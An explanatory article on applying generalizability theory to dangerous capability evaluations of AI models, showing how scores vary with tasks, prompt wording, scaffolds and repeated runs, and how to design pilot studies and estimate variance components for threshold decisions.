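# How dangerous capability scores vary with prompts, scaffolds and repeated runs, and how many conditions a threshold decision needs

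## How generalizability theory treats a capability score

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some have promised extra safeguards if a result crosses a set capability threshold. Generalizability theory comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement. Evaluators can use it to work out how much a score depends on the test conditions, and how many conditions they need to try before they rely on the score.

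In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 40 hacking exercises. The model gets one set of instructions (the prompt) and works through one scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, manages its context and runs its action loop. It makes one run, or independent attempt, at each exercise and solves 12 of the 40. This score of 30% is below the 50% threshold the developer had set, so the developer releases the model without extra safeguards.

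The same model might have scored 25% or 55% under different conditions, and we can't tell from the 30% score alone how much the result would have changed. A differently worded prompt might have prevented a refusal. A few demonstrations (worked examples placed in the prompt) might have made the expected form of the answer clear. Another scaffold might have supplied a debugger or let the model try again after an error. Another random seed, the number that fixes the element of chance in a model's output, might have turned three near misses into solutions, or solutions into near misses.

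Real evaluations can come close to this. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested the model on forty public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a flaw to find a hidden string. They counted the share that the model solved in a single response and found no improvement over its predecessor. After further tests by Amazon's security staff, they judged the model to be within its hacking threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required additional safeguards or a pause. Their notes on individual challenges show one way that conditions can affect a result, because the model correctly outlined an attack but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the working code.

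*FUSE* (2026), a framework for running dangerous capability evaluations, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an attacker along a path to misuse. It treats actual harm separately, because harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the output. Under that definition, if a filter lowers a model's score, the score understates the model's capability.

### Why a low score carries the weight

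A model that breaks into a test server is capable of doing so, but a failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound. The result measures what the developer's own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget brought out, and an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed it. The elicitation gap is the distance between the measured score and the best score that a specified user could obtain. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the evaluators elicited the capability.

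Yet a developer can release a model without safeguards if it scores low. If a poor scaffold caused the low score, a dangerous model goes into use, whereas a high score that came from luck only leads the developer to take some unnecessary precautions.

How much a failure proves depends on the procedure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the extreme example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike. When it fails, the evaluator learns nothing about whether the model is safe. According to the same paper, any observed result depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling of attempts. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same.

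### From one error term to several

Psychologists had already faced this problem when testing people. Classical test theory, long their main tool, writes an observed score as a true score plus one error term, X = T + E. E combines the effects of everything that might have been different, such as the choice of questions, the examiner and the day.

Lee Cronbach, the educational psychologist after whom the reliability coefficient "Cronbach's alpha" is named, came to think this division into true score (T) and error (E) too crude, because different ways of calculating reliability treat different things as error. *Lee J. Cronbach* (Shavelson, 2009) gives the example of memory. If people take the same test twice, remembering their first answers makes their scores more consistent, so the effect of memory counts towards the true score, but it doesn't if they take two parallel versions of the test.

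Generalizability theory began when Cronbach and Goldine Gleser set out to write a handbook of measurement and found that they did not understand reliability well enough to build on it. In 1963 Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser published the theory's first article, which recast reliability as the question of how well one can generalize from one observation to a universe of observations. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended the idea to tests whose conditions vary in more than one respect. Their 1972 book with Nanda gave the full treatment. Most researchers date the theory from that book, according to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), although most of the work behind it was done in the 1960s.

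*An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), replaces X = T + E with X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …, which has a separate term for each source of error. A facet is a kind of condition that can vary. Gleser and her co-authors illustrated it with a patient on a weighing machine, where the facets are time, machine and observer. Eleven in the morning, the machine in Dr King's office and Nurse Thompson are the particular conditions of one weighing. They are of no interest in themselves, because another hour, machine or nurse would have done as well.

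All the acceptable combinations make up the universe, and the average over them is the universe score. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, explain that the theory dropped the phrase "true score" because investigators may want to generalize to different universes, each with its own average. For the hacking test, the universe score is the average the model would get over every exercise, prompt, scaffold and run that the evaluator would accept. Because it is an average, an attacker who searches for the best scaffold may do better than the universe score.

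### Essay prompts and raters, tasks and scaffolds

The standard teaching example, used in Brennan's 1992 instructional module *Generalizability Theory*, is an investigator who wants to measure writing proficiency. She could use many different essay prompts and raters, and she would accept any rater's grade on any prompt. She chooses a sample of prompts, has each person in a sample write on all of them, and has every rater grade every essay. This design is called crossed because every level of one facet is combined with every level of the others.

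She estimates seven variance components from the grades. A variance component is the part of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that comes from one facet or combination of facets. Here are Brennan's invented values, with each component's counterpart in a hacking evaluation.

| Source of variation | Component | In the writing test | In a hacking evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
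| Person | .25 | Some people write better | Some models hack better |
| Essay prompt | .06 | Some topics are harder | Some tasks are harder |
| Rater | .02 | Some raters are stricter | Some scaffolds help every model more |
| Person × essay prompt | .15 | A topic suits one person | A task suits one model |
| Person × rater | .04 | A rater favours one person's style | A scaffold suits one model |
| Essay prompt × rater | .00 | A rater is strict on one topic | A scaffold helps with one task |
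| Residual | .12 | The three-way combination and everything else | The three-way combination and chance between runs |

The components add up to .64. Differences in people's overall writing ability make up .25 of that, or 39%. So if one rater grades one essay from each person, most of the variation in the grades comes from other sources. The match between person and topic accounts for 23%.

The word "prompt" in the table can mislead, because an essay prompt corresponds to a task in an AI evaluation. The wording of the instructions given to a model is a further facet, with no equivalent in Brennan's example. The comparison of scaffolds with raters comes from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which applied the theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents and treated tasks, scaffolds and whole benchmarks as facets. The benchmarks cover areas such as software engineering,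 web navigation and customer service, so the results are a proxy for dangerous capabilities.

Generalizability theory treats runs as repeats within each combination of model, task, prompt and scaffold. This is because two models can share a task, but the third run of one does not correspond to the third run of the other. Repeats are useful because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, shows, an evaluator with only one pass-or-fail result per combination cannot distinguish a model's particular knack for a task from a lucky guess.

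Which facet matters most has to be determined empirically. In the 1980s, the US Congress ordered a large study of job performance in the armed forces, in which Navy machinists, Air Force mechanics and others carried out samples of real tasks while retired specialists judged them. Nobody knew beforehand whether the judges would be consistent. Shavelson reports that scores varied negligibly between judges but substantially between tasks, so it was better to use one well-trained judge and spend the savings on more tasks.

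### The equation for a score

Write m for the model, t for the task, s for the scaffold and r for the run, and leave prompt wording out for the moment. The score from one run is then

$$X_{mtsr} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_t + \nu_s + \nu_{mt} + \nu_{ms} + \nu_{ts} + \nu_{mts} + e_{mtsr}$$

The grand mean μ is the average over all models, tasks, scaffolds and runs. The model effect νₘ is that model's average minus μ, and the task and scaffold effects are defined the same way. The term νₘₛ is the average for one pairing of model and scaffold, minus μ and the separate effects of the two. The last term, e, is the residual, here the chance variation from one run to the next. A model's universe score is μ plus the model's effect. Every other term is error for an evaluator who wants to know about the model. Prompt wording would add another effect, plus a term for each combination it enters.

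Gleser and colleagues note that their version of this equation is a tautology, because the residual is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal. Only the sizes of the terms are informative, and those come from variances.

The variance of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, which measures how far they move together. Suppose the evaluator draws models, tasks and scaffolds at random and independently. Knowing that a hard task came up then gives no hint about which scaffold came up, so the covariance between their effects is zero. The combined terms have no covariance with the others either, because each of them averages to zero over every facet it contains. Only the variances are left:

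$$\sigma^2(X) = \sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{mt} + \sigma^2_{ms} + \sigma^2_{ts} + \sigma^2_{mts} + \sigma^2_e$$

The theory assumes independent draws, an assumption AI evaluators can easily violate. If a team uses its best scaffold only on the hardest tasks, the effects of scaffold and task are confounded and the simple sum no longer holds.

### Main effects and interactions

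A main effect is a condition's average effect across everything it is combined with. An interaction is the part of a result that depends on a particular combination of conditions. The invented scores below show two models under two scaffolds, first with main effects alone and then with an interaction.

| | Main effects only: scaffold 1 | Main effects only: scaffold 2 | With an interaction: scaffold 1 | With an interaction: scaffold 2 |
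|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Scaffold 2 raises scores by ten points on average in both halves of the table. In the left half it raises each model's score by ten points, while in the right half it raises model A's by thirty and lowers model B's by ten. Model A scores 30% with scaffold 1 in both halves, so an evaluator who tested only that combination could not know which half applied. If the threshold is 50%, model A stays below it with both scaffolds in the left half but exceeds it with scaffold 2 in the right half.

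The main effect of the scaffold doesn't change a ranking of models, because it moves every model's score equally. Hardy and colleagues therefore leave it out of their formula for the reliability of rankings. A threshold decision compares one model's score with a fixed line, so the analysis has to include the main effect. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by ten points can put a dangerous model below the line.

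Both patterns appear in real scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test of three models under four scaffolds on the same 15 retail customer-service tasks, again a proxy. One scaffold gave all three models their lowest scores, which looks like a main effect. Another, which supplied demonstrations, tripled the gap between two of the models, which looks like an interaction. The largest change in one model's score was from 67% to 40%. Each model ran each task only once under each scaffold, so one task changes a score by almost seven points, and chance may account for some of the pattern.

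Interactions can add as much variance as the differences the evaluator wants to measure. Shavelson and Webb describe a study of 20 disaster survivors, each of whom talked to two interviewers while two raters scored their anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the variance from the interaction between survivor and interviewer was 1.82. In AI testing, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on four safety benchmarks under four scaffolds, and attributed about 59% of the random variance to the interaction between model and benchmark. Those benchmarks measure safety rather than the ability to do harm, and five models are too few for a firm estimate.

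### Pilot study and design projection

Evaluators apply the theory in two stages. In a pilot study (a G study), they test several models under several levels of each facet and estimate the variance components. In a design projection (a D study), they use those estimates to calculate how precise a proposed evaluation would be before running it. The calculation divides the variance from each source of error by the number of conditions that the evaluation would average over. In Brennan's example, the error variance around a person's universe score falls from .39 with one essay and one rater to .12 with three essays and two raters. The developer in the opening case has no such estimates. When a design contains only one condition of a facet, nobody can estimate how much that facet matters, which NCME's slides call "the problem of one." To give the 30% a margin of error that covers prompt, scaffold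 and chance, the developer would need at least a second prompt, a second scaffold and a second run of each exercise.

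## Stating what the score must hold for and choosing the conditions to vary

The evaluator has to write down the claim that the score should support before the developer pays to test a second prompt, a second scaffold and a second run. "This model solves fewer than half of exercises like these" and "this model hacks worse than its predecessor" require different calculations, even on the same data. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), begins with defining the objective. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out practice shared by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the same advice.

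To make a claim exact in generalizability theory, the evaluator decides what the score describes, whether the claim is about rank or level, which conditions are fixed, and whether the target is an average or a best result. Each decision can change whether a variance component counts as signal (differences the evaluator wants to detect) or error (differences that might not appear in another, equally acceptable test). Brennan distinguishes the universe of admissible observations, which the pilot study samples, from the universe of generalization, which the final conclusion covers. The evaluator can narrow the conclusion after the pilot but can't widen it.

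Brennan's invented variance components can be treated as results from a hacking evaluation to show how much depends on the claim. In this example, every model attempts the same three tasks once, with one scaffold. Averaging over the three tasks divides every component that involves tasks by three, and all the components then add up to .42. The table sorts them for each of six claims.

| Claim | Signal | Error | Signal as a share of both |
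|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of models, over scaffolds like this one | .25 | .13 | .66 |
| Level of a model, over scaffolds like this one | .25 | .17 | .60 |
| Rank of models, with this scaffold only | .29 | .09 | .76 |
| Level of a model, with this scaffold only | .29 | .11 | .73 |
| Rank of model–scaffold systems | .31 | .09 | .78 |
| Level of a model–scaffold system | .31 | .11 | .74 |

### A model or a whole system

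A score can describe a model or a model combined with one scaffold. If people can reach the model only through the developer's product, the evaluator can measure that product, because it is what they could misuse. If people can call the model from their own software or download it, they'll use their own scaffolds, so the score has to describe the model.

Hardy and colleagues write the two cases as two formulas for the reliability of a ranking. With $n_t$ tasks and $n_s$ scaffolds, the formula for models is

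$$E\rho^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mts,e}}{n_t n_s}}$$

and the formula for systems is

$$E\rho^2_{\text{system}} = \frac{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{ms}}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{ms} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mt} + \sigma^2_{ts} + \sigma^2_{mts,e}}{n_t}}$$

The subscript "mts,e" marks the three-way interaction combined with chance variation between runs. The interaction between model and scaffold, σ²ₘₛ, counts as error when ranking models and as signal when ranking systems. A scaffold that happens to suit one model misleads an evaluator who is ranking models, but it is a real advantage of that system. Hardy and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking on nine agent benchmarks, and system rankings were more reliable on all nine.

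### A rank or a level

The main effects of task and scaffold count as error when estimating a model's level of capability, but not when ranking models, as long as every model gets the same tasks and scaffolds. If one model got easier tasks, the difference in difficulty would add error to the ranking too.

Generalizability theory uses the generalizability coefficient for claims about rank and the index of dependability (Φ) for claims about level. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025) calculates both for the writing test with three essays and two raters. The error variance is .09 for rank and .12 for level, which gives coefficients of .74 and .68.

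A capability threshold decision depends on a model's absolute score, not on its rank among other models. Hardy and colleagues, who mention thresholds as an example, warn that reliable rankings do not imply reliable scores, and they found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Both reliability coefficients also rise when the models in the pilot differ more from one another, but those differences don't affect whether one particular model is below 50%. To judge that, the evaluator needs the absolute error variance, which is .17 in the table if the claim covers other scaffolds and .11 if it doesn't.

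### Fixed and random conditions

A facet is random if the tested conditions represent a larger set and the evaluator would have accepted others from that set. It is fixed if the claim covers only the tested conditions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes this distinction for benchmark questions. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as a model's performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" as the model's performance over all questions like them. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the benchmark is only a sample of those questions. In NIST's comparison of 22 language models on general benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

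If the evaluator fixes a facet, its interaction with the model becomes signal. In the table, narrowing the claim from "scaffolds like this one" to "this scaffold only" raises the coefficient for ranking models from .66 to .76. The data are the same, but the .04 for the interaction between model and scaffold now counts as signal instead of error. Evaluators can no longer use the score to predict how the model would do with an attacker's scaffold.

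*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test questions and prompt wordings as random, and models and temperature as fixed. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each next word is. Random error shrinks as the evaluator averages over more questions or wordings. For a fixed condition, Messing advises reporting how much the result changes from one level to another.

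Scaffolds cannot be drawn at random, because there is no list of all of them. An evaluator who treats them as a random sample assumes that the three or four at hand resemble those that attackers would use. That assumption is weak if one team wrote all the evaluator's scaffolds.

### The average or the best

Suppose a model scores 20%, 30% and 55% with three scaffolds, and the threshold is 50%. Its average is 35%, below the threshold, but an attacker who tries all three will use the one that scores 55%. Testing more scaffolds of the same kind would make the estimate of the average more precise without bringing it closer to 55%.

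The spread between scaffolds is error when the score is meant to estimate average performance. It has to be included in an estimate of the best result a capable misuser would reach, because the best score lies further above the average when scaffolds differ more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accordingly recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It also lets evaluators give each model a different prompt when they want to measure what the model can do, provided they score every answer the same way.

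Searching for the best result is called elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute lists techniques such as prompting a model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line, and generating several answers and keeping the best. The best score found can overstate a model's capability, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The network therefore advises evaluators to tune prompts and settings on one set of tasks, typically 70–80% of the total, and to report the score on the rest.

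Messing treats a similar search as cheating when a company submits 27 versions of a model to a leaderboard and publishes only the top score, because this inflates the result. An attacker who tries 27 prompts, however, keeps any gain that came from the prompt and loses only the part that came from luck. Most misuse thresholds concern such an attacker, so the best result is the more natural target, but the evaluator still needs the variance components to know which conditions are worth searching.

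### When prompts are interchangeable

To treat prompt wording as a random facet, the evaluator needs prompts that all ask for the same thing. Messing's rule requires the variants to share the same task or marking guide, test material inserted into the prompt, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. "Find the flag hidden on this server" and "This server contains a hidden flag; recover it" meet this rule. Adding "the password file is readable" breaks it by giving help with the task, and adding "think step by step" breaks it by changing the level of reasoning.

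Messing ran into the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and all the components involving prompts made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer answers, and many were cut off at the length limit. Marking those answers as wrong would have raised prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded that wording because it had changed the answer format. An evaluator who kept it would have concluded that the models were extremely sensitive to wording, even though the length limit had caused the increase.

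Even among proper paraphrases, one wording is not enough. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, define a model's accuracy on a question as its average over all natural rephrasings. They prove that if a benchmark's wordings are not independent draws from those rephrasings, its scores can't separate skill at the question from the effect of the wording, because adding any amount to one and subtracting it from the other gives the same scores. They tested seven small open models on eight general reasoning and language tasks, which serve here as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. The benchmark's own wording shifted the score systematically in 38 of the 56 model-task pairs, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction.

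A demonstration fails Messing's rule because it can reveal both the answer format and a method. It is better to treat "no demonstration" and "three demonstrations" as levels of a separate, fixed facet. Messing also counts each scaffold as another prompt variant. This is convenient for a leaderboard, but a hacking evaluation needs to treat prompt wording and scaffold as separate facets, because rewording an instruction takes almost no effort and building a scaffold can take weeks.

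### Why a token budget works like a dose

Messing compares temperature to the dose of a drug, and the comparison fits the token budget even better. Budgets can be ordered by size, and a larger one generally gives the model more chances to succeed. An attacker chooses a budget rather than drawing one at random, so an average over runs at 100,000 tokens and runs at 5 million doesn't describe any actual user.

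The evaluator should fix the budget at what the specified attacker could spend and, where possible, report the score at several budgets as a curve. Two models' curves can cross, so even their ranking may hold only at the stated budget. The same applies to reasoning effort, a setting on many models that controls how long they work before answering.

### Facets that stay hidden

A facet with only one level in the test is easy to overlook because nothing in the results reveals it, but it still affects the scores. An evaluator who runs every model with one scaffold has fixed the scaffold, even without deciding to. The variance that looks like differences between models is then σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ, or .29 instead of .25 in Brennan's numbers.

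The scorer is often hidden in this way. Messing had three AI judges rate 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7%, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that national AI institutes met the same problem. In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of private information, one AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. Both results concern whether a model behaves safely, not what it can do. The choice of judge could matter a great deal for a long written answer about a pathogen, though a hacking challenge with a single correct string leaves little room for judgement.

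The model itself can also change under the same name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve one model with different context lengths or different quantisation (storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory). Faulty serving software can also weaken the model. Evaluators should record the version, the provider and whether the safeguards were on, and compare a few early results with the developer's published scores to catch a degraded copy.

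Tool sets and software faults are part of the scaffold and easy to overlook. A missing program or a blocked download looks like a failure of the model unless someone reads the transcripts.

### Crossed, nested and one-at-a-time designs

After choosing the facets, the evaluator must decide which combinations to run. With three prompts, three scaffolds and three temperatures, a crossed design has 27 combinations. A one-at-a-time design has only seven: a baseline and six variations that each change one setting. In a nested design, each level of one facet appears with only one level of another, as when each company's model runs only in that company's scaffolds.

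| Design | What it can identify | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed, with repeated runs | Every main effect and interaction among the chosen facets | Nothing among those facets |
| Crossed, with one run each | Main effects and smaller interactions | The highest-order interaction and chance |
| Nested: several scaffolds for each model, none shared | Differences between models, and differences between scaffolds within a model | The scaffold's general quality and its fit with the model |
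| Nested: one scaffold for each model | Differences between systems | Model, scaffold and their interaction |
| One at a time | The effect of each change from the baseline | All interactions between the changed settings |

Nesting tasks within benchmarks is harmless, because a task usually belongs to only one benchmark and nobody needs to know how it would work in another. Nesting scaffolds within models is worse, because a good model in a poor scaffold can score the same as a poor model in a good one.

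Leaderboards tend to include results for some combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark but not others. In the data that Hardy and colleagues used, eight of the nine main benchmarks shared one scaffold, and a second scaffold linked the ninth to the others. Such links let a statistical model separate part of the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. If two groups of results have no AI model or scaffold in common, the data can't be used to separate these effects, however many tasks each group contains.

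One-at-a-time designs require few combinations of conditions, and they work well if the effects add up. Suppose a new prompt raises a score from 30% to 32%, and a new scaffold raises it from 30% to 33%. If the effects add, the two together give 35%. But if the new prompt explains how to use a debugger that only the new scaffold supplies, the two together might give 60%, and a one-at-a-time design wouldn't show this because it doesn't include that combination.

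### The joint exercise on Cybench and Intercode

The cybersecurity part of the joint exercise measured a dangerous capability while varying one condition at a time, although its hacking challenges are simpler than attacks on real networks. The UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, E and F, on the 40 professional-level challenges of Cybench and the 79 generally easier ones of Intercode. In the baseline, each model made 10 attempts at every challenge at a temperature of 0.7, with up to 2.5 million tokens and tools for running Bash commands and Python scripts. The teams then varied temperature, token limit, tools and prompt separately.

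Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results and found that the choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Neither the prompt nor the removal of a tool had a significant effect, and higher temperatures significantly worsened only model E's results. The average success rates under the three prompts were as follows.

| | Original prompt | Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning and one demonstration |
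|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, Intercode | 0.675 | 0.620 | 0.628 |
| Model F, Intercode | 0.565 | 0.556 | 0.508 |
| Model E, Cybench | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Model F, Cybench | 0.082 | not stated | 0.077 |

The prompts may matter more than the lack of a significant effect suggests. Under the second prompt, Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 0.675 to 0.620, a drop of about four of the 79 challenges. Its success rate under that prompt had a standard deviation of 0.045 between attempts, so the average of ten attempts has a standard error of about 0.014, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop on these 79 challenges. Model F barely changed under the same prompt, and E's lead shrank from 11 points to about 6. With the third prompt, the lead was 12 points. The effect of the prompt seems to depend on the model, but the statistical analysis estimated a single effect of each prompt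 for both models and both benchmarks, and the only interaction it included was between model and temperature.

These prompts were not interchangeable in Messing's sense either, so the exercise gives little idea of how much scores vary between equivalent wordings. Both alternatives changed the reasoning instruction, and the third prompt also added a demonstration, so it is unclear which change lowered the scores.

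The teams tried temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. On Intercode, model E's average score fell by about 39% from the lowest temperature to the highest, while the number of distinct actions it took rose by about 142%. Model F's results hardly changed. (The summary of key findings swaps the two models.) But model F could choose only among the 64 most likely next tokens, whereas model E had no such limit. Seah and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference, in which case the difference comes from the sampling settings rather than the models.

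Raising the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and the gains had levelled off before 1 million. Yet model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, compared with 19% for model F, which tended to give up early. Model E was mostly repeating itself, so more tokens didn't help. The teams estimated the results at smaller limits by counting a success only if the original run had stayed within that limit. They had no data for model F on Cybench at 5 million tokens, and they caution that stronger models may make better use of a higher limit.

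Removing a tool lowered success slightly. The largest drop came when model E lost the Bash tool. Bash and Python were both still installed on the machine, and the prompt still mentioned the missing tool. The models often worked around the loss, for example by running Bash commands from inside a Python script, but this used more tokens. Removing the Python tool raised token use on Intercode 13-fold for model E and 120-fold for model F.

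Some failures had little to do with hacking skill. A keyword search found signs of software faults in 40% of model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of model E's. One challenge required a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't download, and both models failed it all ten times. Another named the wrong file in its instructions, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Capable models could have worked around many of these faults, so the scores may be too low. In the variance components, a fault that stops every model is counted as task difficulty, and one that stops only some models is counted as an interaction between model and task.

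Repeated attempts had the clearest effect on the results. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode challenges (49%) in some attempts but not in others, and model F did so on 45 (57%). A single attempt at any of these could have succeeded or failed, while an attacker who needs only one success in ten attempts would have solved them all. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, largely because averaging over five attempts removes 80% of the variance due to chance between runs, and another five remove only a further 10%. More attempts also don't reduce the uncertainty from having only 79 challenges.

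Because the teams changed one setting at a time, nobody knows how the settings combine. Removing the Python tool hurt performance little with 2.5 million tokens, but it made the models use far more of them, so it might hurt performance seriously under a tight limit. A prompt explaining the workaround might then recover most of the loss. For each model, the exercise used about ten combinations of settings, whereas crossing all of its temperatures, token limits, prompts and tool sets would have taken 90. A smaller crossed design was feasible, since two prompts, two tool sets and two token limits make only eight combinations.

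## Estimating the variance components from a pilot study

After a crossed pilot, the evaluator has to estimate the variance components from a table of passes and failures. She can do this by hand if the pilot is small and complete. Suppose one AI model attempts 40 hacking tasks with each of three scaffolds, and runs each combination of task and scaffold five times, for 600 runs in all. Every run uses the same prompt, and the example ignores any effect of its wording for now.

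### From mean squares to components

The evaluator first calculates four mean squares. For tasks, she averages the 15 runs of each task, takes the variance of the 40 averages and multiplies it by 15. For scaffolds, she takes the variance of the three scaffold averages and multiplies it by 200, the number of runs in each average. For the interaction, she measures how far each of the 120 cells (one task with one scaffold) departs from the value expected from its task and scaffold averages. For runs, she takes the variance of the five runs within each cell and averages it over all the cells. The multiplication puts the mean squares on the scale of a single run, so all four would have the same expected value if only chance affected the results.

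The 40 task averages differ partly because some tasks are harder. They also differ because some tasks happen to suit these scaffolds, and because 15 runs don't cancel out chance completely. The scaffolds' main effects play no part, since every task met the same three scaffolds. The variance of the task averages therefore has an expected value of σ²ₜ + σ²ₜₛ/3 + σ²ₑ/15, and multiplying by 15 gives the expected mean square:

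$$E(MS_t) = 15\sigma^2_t + 5\sigma^2_{ts} + \sigma^2_e$$

The same reasoning gives the other three.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 39 | 1.536 | σ²ₑ + 5σ²ₜₛ + 15σ²ₜ | (1.536 − 0.186)/15 = 0.090 |
| Scaffolds | 2 | 1.386 | σ²ₑ + 5σ²ₜₛ + 200σ²ₛ | (1.386 − 0.186)/200 = 0.006 |
| Task × scaffold | 78 | 0.186 | σ²ₑ + 5σ²ₜₛ | (0.186 − 0.086)/5 = 0.020 |
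| Runs | 480 | 0.086 | σ²ₑ | 0.086 |

The evaluator works from the bottom row of the table upwards. The mean square for runs, 0.086, is the estimate of the run-to-run variance. Subtracting it from the interaction's mean square, 0.186, leaves five times the interaction component. Subtracting 0.186 from the mean squares for tasks and scaffolds leaves a multiple of each effect's own component.

If she skipped the subtraction, she would use the raw variance of the task averages, 0.102, as the task component, which is 14% too high. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same bias when evaluators estimate each model's ability separately and then take the variance of the estimates, because errors in the estimates make the models look more different than they are.

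Because the pilot has only one AI model, its task component includes both general difficulty and this model's particular trouble with certain tasks. Its scaffold component likewise includes how well each scaffold suits this model. This does no harm if the claim is about the model's level, because both parts are error. A claim about rank requires several models and a longer formula. In Brennan's writing test, the component for persons is

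$$\hat\sigma^2_p = \frac{MS_p - MS_{pt} - MS_{pr} + MS_{ptr}}{n_t n_r}$$

where p, t and r stand for person, essay prompt and rater. Each of the two subtracted mean squares contains the residual, so subtracting both removes it once too often, and the last term restores it.

### How little three scaffolds reveal

The scaffold component of 0.006 comes from only three averages, which lie about eight percentage points apart. The averages for another three scaffolds could easily have been much closer together or much further apart. *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability* reports that Brennan called this sampling error in the components an "Achilles heel".

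The evaluator can calculate how uncertain the figure is. University of South Carolina's *STAT 516 Lec 08* gives the standard result for a design with one random facet, which also applies to this crossed design. If scaffold effects follow a normal distribution, the sum of squares for scaffolds divided by its expected mean square follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scaffolds. The sum of squares is 2 × 1.386 = 2.772. A chi-square value with two degrees of freedom falls between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of samples, so the interval for the expected mean square is 2.772/7.38 = 0.376 to 2.772/0.0506 = 54.8. Subtracting 0.186 and dividing by 200 gives an interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.27 for the scaffold component.

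The top of that interval is impossible, since the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. The pilot effectively puts no upper limit on how much scaffolds matter. For the task component, estimated from 40 tasks, the same calculation gives an interval of 0.056 to 0.156.

Real data can produce even wider intervals. In an example from Purdue University course slides, several operators measured a set of parts. The estimated variance component for operators is 0.0106, with a 95% interval from 0.0011 to 3.7 trillion. A cruder method, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, gives −0.05 to 0.08. This interval includes negative variances, which are impossible, and badly understates how large the component could be.

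More runs with the same three scaffolds would barely help, because the degrees of freedom would stay at two. The evaluator could instead spread the 600 runs over ten scaffolds, with 20 tasks and three runs per cell. If the true components matched the estimates, a typical interval for scaffolds would then run from about 0.002 to 0.026. The interval for tasks would widen only a little, to between 0.05 and 0.20. The main obstacle is the work of building ten scaffolds. An evaluator who has only three can report each scaffold's score and treat any estimate of the scaffold component as a guess.

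### The full example

From here on, the invented example includes prompt wording, and the AI model's mean score is 30%. The square root of each variance component gives its typical size in percentage points.

| Source of variation | Component | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.090 | 30 points |
| Prompt | 0.001 | 3 points |
| Scaffold | 0.006 | 8 points |
| Task × prompt | 0.006 | 8 points |
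| Task × scaffold | 0.020 | 14 points |
| Prompt × scaffold | 0.001 | 3 points |
| Runs | 0.086 | 29 points |
| Total | 0.210 | 46 points |

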